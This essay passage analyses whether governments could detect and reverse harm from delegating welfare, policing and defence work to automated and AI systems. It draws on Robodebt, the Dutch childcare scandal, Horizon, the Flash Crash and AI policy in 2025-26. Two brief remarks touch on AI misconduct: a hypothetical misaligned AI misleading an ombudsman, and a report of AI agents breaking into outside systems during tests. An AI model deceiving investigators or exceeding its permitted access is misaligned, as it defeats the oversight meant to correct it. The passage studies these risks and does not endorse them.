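In the historical record, refusal by soldiers and officials has been a real but patchy safeguard. It has worked best when a ruler needed many soldiers quickly to act against a large unarmed crowd that could have included the soldiers' relatives. It has done little for minorities, foreigners or people targeted by name. Nobody can measure its overall effect with a single number, because the statistics cannot separate defections that brought governments down from those that followed their fall, and they omit orders that leaders were afraid to give.

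None of this evidence comes from a state that needed almost no human staff. The oil states hired soldiers, and the Chinese police kept recruiting. Conclusions about a fully automated government are therefore extrapolations and could be wrong in either direction. A well-designed system might refuse more massacres than people ever have. But the arithmetic of the ten army units suggests that refusal becomes much less effective as a ruler needs fewer people, and this is the main danger. The engineers who maintain the machines could still refuse, but a ruler who depends on 50 of them can find out what each one wants, which he could never do with 50,000 soldiers.

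## Whether institutions could notice a loss of control and reverse it

Even when nobody refuses a bad order, a country can still notice the damage later and undo it. Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have done this after automated systems helped harm large numbers of people, but each took years. The software was much simpler than today's AI, so these cases are only a rough guide to whether a government could take back work it had given to machines.

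### The stages of correction

Suppose again that a benefit system wrongly refuses 8,000 people a year. Each claimant knows only about her own refusal, so a charity, a journalist or a legislator's office usually has to connect the cases before anyone notices the pattern. Somebody with the legal right to complain must then do so, which takes time and often a lawyer. A court, ombudsman or auditor has to find out what went wrong. Then a minister or judge has to order the system to stop, and technicians have to carry out the order. Finally, somebody has to decide the claims in another way.

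People outside the system have to notice a problem, complain about it and investigate it. AI could help them, for instance by finding a pattern in thousands of letters refusing benefits. But if the auditor uses the same model as the benefit office, both may misread a medical report in the same way. Stopping the system requires cooperation inside the department as well as an order from outside. Returning to the old way of working requires trained staff, whom the department may no longer have.

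A department can also prevent a ruling against it without breaking any law. Suppose 5% of the 8,000 appeal, and the department pays all 400 in full before any hearing. At $6,000 each, this costs $2.4 million. The department keeps the other $45.6 million, and no judge considers the faulty rule.

### Four past failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared what people on benefits had said they earned with what their employers had told the tax office. The employers' figures often covered a whole year, so the software spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The government demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes five years after the fact.

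Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023; overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times), the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and it left a telephone number off them so that people would have to respond online.

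By Christmas 2016, newspapers were full of stories about false debts. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix some of the problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics for two more years, so the investigation probably prolonged the scheme. The Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

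Several members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. When a woman named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. A second case forced the government to give up averaging that November.

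The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was caused more by the law than by software. As the law was then interpreted, parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs could lose the whole allowance and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority chose whom to check partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in August 2017, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

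*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that government, parliament and judges had all failed to protect people, and warned that the causes remained. Legislators and journalists had pushed for a tougher policy on fraud. These failures count against the view that institutions serve people because people staff them, since people staffed all of these institutions.

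Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the people who ran its branches pay the missing sums, and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. For most of the years in which these prosecutions took place, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. By 2004 an independent expert in one civil case had found signs of serious faults, but the Post Office settled out of court and went on prosecuting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

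The fourth case ended much faster. On 6 May 2010, a large American investor used a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion without taking account of price or time. Other trading programs reacted, and within minutes American share prices fell by several per cent. The regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed.

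| Case | Start | First credible warning | Halt | People affected and redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | A$746 million refunded to about 381,000 people from 2020; A$1.75 billion of debts cancelled; about A$587 million in compensation agreed since |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005, when the benefits law took effect | August 2017, from the national ombudsman | October 2019, when the court dropped the all-or-nothing rule | 43,753 recognised victims; more than €1.7 billion in compensation by the end of 2025 |
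| Horizon prosecutions | About 2000 | By 2004, from an expert in a court case | 2015, when the Post Office stopped prosecuting | About £1,666 million paid to more than 13,300 claimants by July 2026, including many whom nobody prosecuted |
| Flash Crash | 2:32 p.m., 6 May 2010 | None beforehand; the fall was visible within minutes | 2:45 p.m. the same day | Number of people unknown; exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades that evening |

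The Flash Crash was easy to notice because everyone in the market could see the prices. Nobody had to complain, the exchange had agreed the stopping rule in advance, and a five-second pause did little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's circuit breaker for a benefit office would work similarly. But a circuit breaker catches a system that departs from its plan, and is little help when the plan itself is wrong. It would not have caught Robodebt, because the government wanted to send out huge numbers of debt notices.

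Compensating people took even longer than halting the scheme. Australians settled their class action over robodebt before the royal commission had uncovered some of the most important evidence. That was the main argument for reopening the settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that those who asked for an individual assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the halt. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt has cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

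British redress was also slow at first. The largest Horizon scheme opened in 2020 but made 63% of its payments in 2025, according to Asian Trader (2026). The overall total in the table comes from the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

Court orders often failed to make the Dutch government's redress agency decide cases on time. According to the government's answers to parliament, printed in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date. It missed the deadline 14,083 times, or nearly four times in five. A quick first check had also rejected 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, roughly four times what parents had received in the two main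 forms of compensation.

These cases give some support to people who trust institutions. Courts, journalists and inquiries eventually stopped the harm without a revolution. But the cases are a biased sample, because a scandal becomes famous only after somebody uncovers it. Other faulty systems may have harmed people without anyone ever tracing the harm back to them.

None of the four systems could resist correction. In Robodebt, officials rather than the software hid the 2014 legal advice and persuaded the Ombudsman that averaging was lawful. The royal commission exposed them by questioning 115 witnesses and obtaining more than 958,000 documents. A misaligned AI system might mislead an ombudsman more skilfully, and there might be no junior official who remembered the truth and could testify under oath. But a well-designed system could keep a fuller record than any official does. Investigators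 would need a copy of that record that the system could not alter, and enough skill to understand it.

### Whether people would push back in time

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out protest and political reversals, and argues that people could also respond before the danger arrives. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they might restrict it so severely that it never does. Their expectations would change the outcome, as in a bank run, where a bank fails because enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money.

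Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. He also expects workers and companies whose income depends on AI to mobilise in its defence, while people who have lost their jobs or autonomy organise against them. He does not predict who would win. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

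By then, people may have too little leverage to force a reversal. In the earlier strike example, automation cut the government's cost from a one-month general strike from $70 billion to $11 billion. Suppose that cost falls steadily over 20 years, while the cost of giving the work back to people rises steadily from $10 billion to $60 billion because the trained staff have left. Giving in would be less expensive for the government than the strike only during the first 11 years.

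If the harm becomes obvious in year nine and people need three years to organise, they are a year too late. If they could afford to strike for two months without wages, they would have until about year 15. A government might give in for other reasons, such as fear of losing an election, and these figures are only illustrative. But they show how ten million people in the streets in year 18 might achieve less than one million in year five, which makes the size of a protest a poor guide to its chances.

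Jedlička could reply that people who act on warnings do not have to wait until year nine. A lot therefore depends on whether people respond to what they expect from AI or only to harm they have already suffered. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer early evidence on this.

### What governments and voters did in 2025 and 2026

Some American states have acted on warnings about AI. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a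 company's annual revenue. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Of these three laws, only California's changed what developers had to do in 2026. All three should help outsiders notice and investigate problems, but they regulate the companies that build the most capable models and barely cover a welfare office or police force that uses one. California's law also targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Wrongly refusing 8,000 people a total of $48 million would fall far short of those thresholds.

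The European Union passed AI rules that cover welfare offices, police and courts, then delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of those duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026. An agency that bought a benefit system in autumn 2026 therefore did not yet have to assign trained people with real authority to oversee it, though older rules on automated decisions still applied. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026, which suggests that European legislators could act quickly against a harm that everyone could see.

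AI was also a prominent issue in the American elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the issue did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The new Congress does not sit until January, so nothing has changed in practice yet. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which could at least force agencies and companies to hand over evidence.

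AI companies disagreed about slowing down. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies and governments coordinate to slow development. He also wanted independent evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading companies, the Associated Press reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a slower pace, though he said progress would still be rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

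On 18 September, two days after that report, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed not to compete, which antitrust law forbids (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, but Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

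The clearest practical result was that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators the access Amodei had described. That could help people notice and investigate dangers, if the evaluators are free to publish their findings. There was no sign of a coordinated pause. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra. The lawsuit also shows that an institution can obstruct a correction while doing its ordinary job, since antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less.

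Jedlička was right that people would react, and some reacted to dangers that had not yet happened. But none of these measures took a task in policing, defence or welfare back from a machine. Voters had more immediate worries, and in Europe legislators postponed the rules that mattered most for public agencies. His account includes counter-mobilisation, so it can explain this outcome too, but that makes it hard to prove wrong. People still had nearly all their economic and political leverage in 2026. If they do little to limit delegation while they have that leverage, the argument that they will act in time becomes weaker.

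### What makes delegation hard to undo

San Francisco's supervisors withdrew their permission for armed police robots within a week in 2022. This was easy because nobody yet depended on the robots. Such a reversal is harder once the staff who did the work have left. When the online system for Australia's Robodebt scheme failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. It could do this partly because it still employed people who had checked such files by hand.

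Rivals matter most in defence. Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every drone strike. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but they cannot easily tell which mode a drone's software will use in a war. Either country could comply for years and then switch to automatic firing in an afternoon. A general who suspects the other country might do this has good reason to keep her own automatic firing system, even if she thinks both countries would be safer without one.

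A welfare department's difficulty is more likely to come from its supplier. In the earlier example, software handled 400,000 claims for $5.4 million a year, against $20 million for caseworkers. Once the caseworkers have left, the supplier could raise its price to nearly $20 million, and probably higher, before rehiring became cheaper, because the department would also have to pay for training. The department would lose most of the saving that persuaded it to automate. It could protect itself by keeping some caseworkers, or by requiring the supplier to store records in a format that a competitor could use.

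An institution may keep using a supplier that has a terrible reputation. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025, ten years after it stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence. It needed a system for its daily accounts, and replacing Horizon had proved slow and difficult. Jedlička argues that systems such as railways often become locked in less because of technical merit than because of money already spent, settled routines and the need for everyone's equipment to work together. Similarly, any replacement for a benefit system that exchanges data with tax offices, banks and courts would have to work with all of them.

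AI contracts add a further problem, because the supplier may keep the model on its own computers. Trump's memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to make sure that a company cannot switch off a system they depend on. This protection is much less useful to an agency that wants to stop using the system, because the agency would then need its own records, a replacement and staff who understand how the old system made its decisions.

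Citizens' dependence on a service may be the biggest obstacle to stopping it. Robodebt and the Horizon prosecutions were unusually easy to stop in this respect, because ending them deprived nobody of a payment and immediately helped the people they had targeted. Most of what a state does is harder to stop. More than six million Dutch households rely on the national benefits service, which expects to pay out about €22 billion in 2026, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Stopping it for one month would withhold about €1.8 billion that families need for rent, childcare and health costs.

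A judge who found that the hypothetical benefit system wrongly refused 8,000 people a year would face the same difficulty. If she ordered the department to switch it off, all 400,000 claimants might have to wait. She would more likely leave it running and set the department a deadline to fix it, as Dutch judges did thousands of times with the redress agency. The department would then probably ask its supplier for the fix. Her order would be more effective if the department could move the disputed claims to trained caseworkers the next morning while the system continued to pay everyone else.
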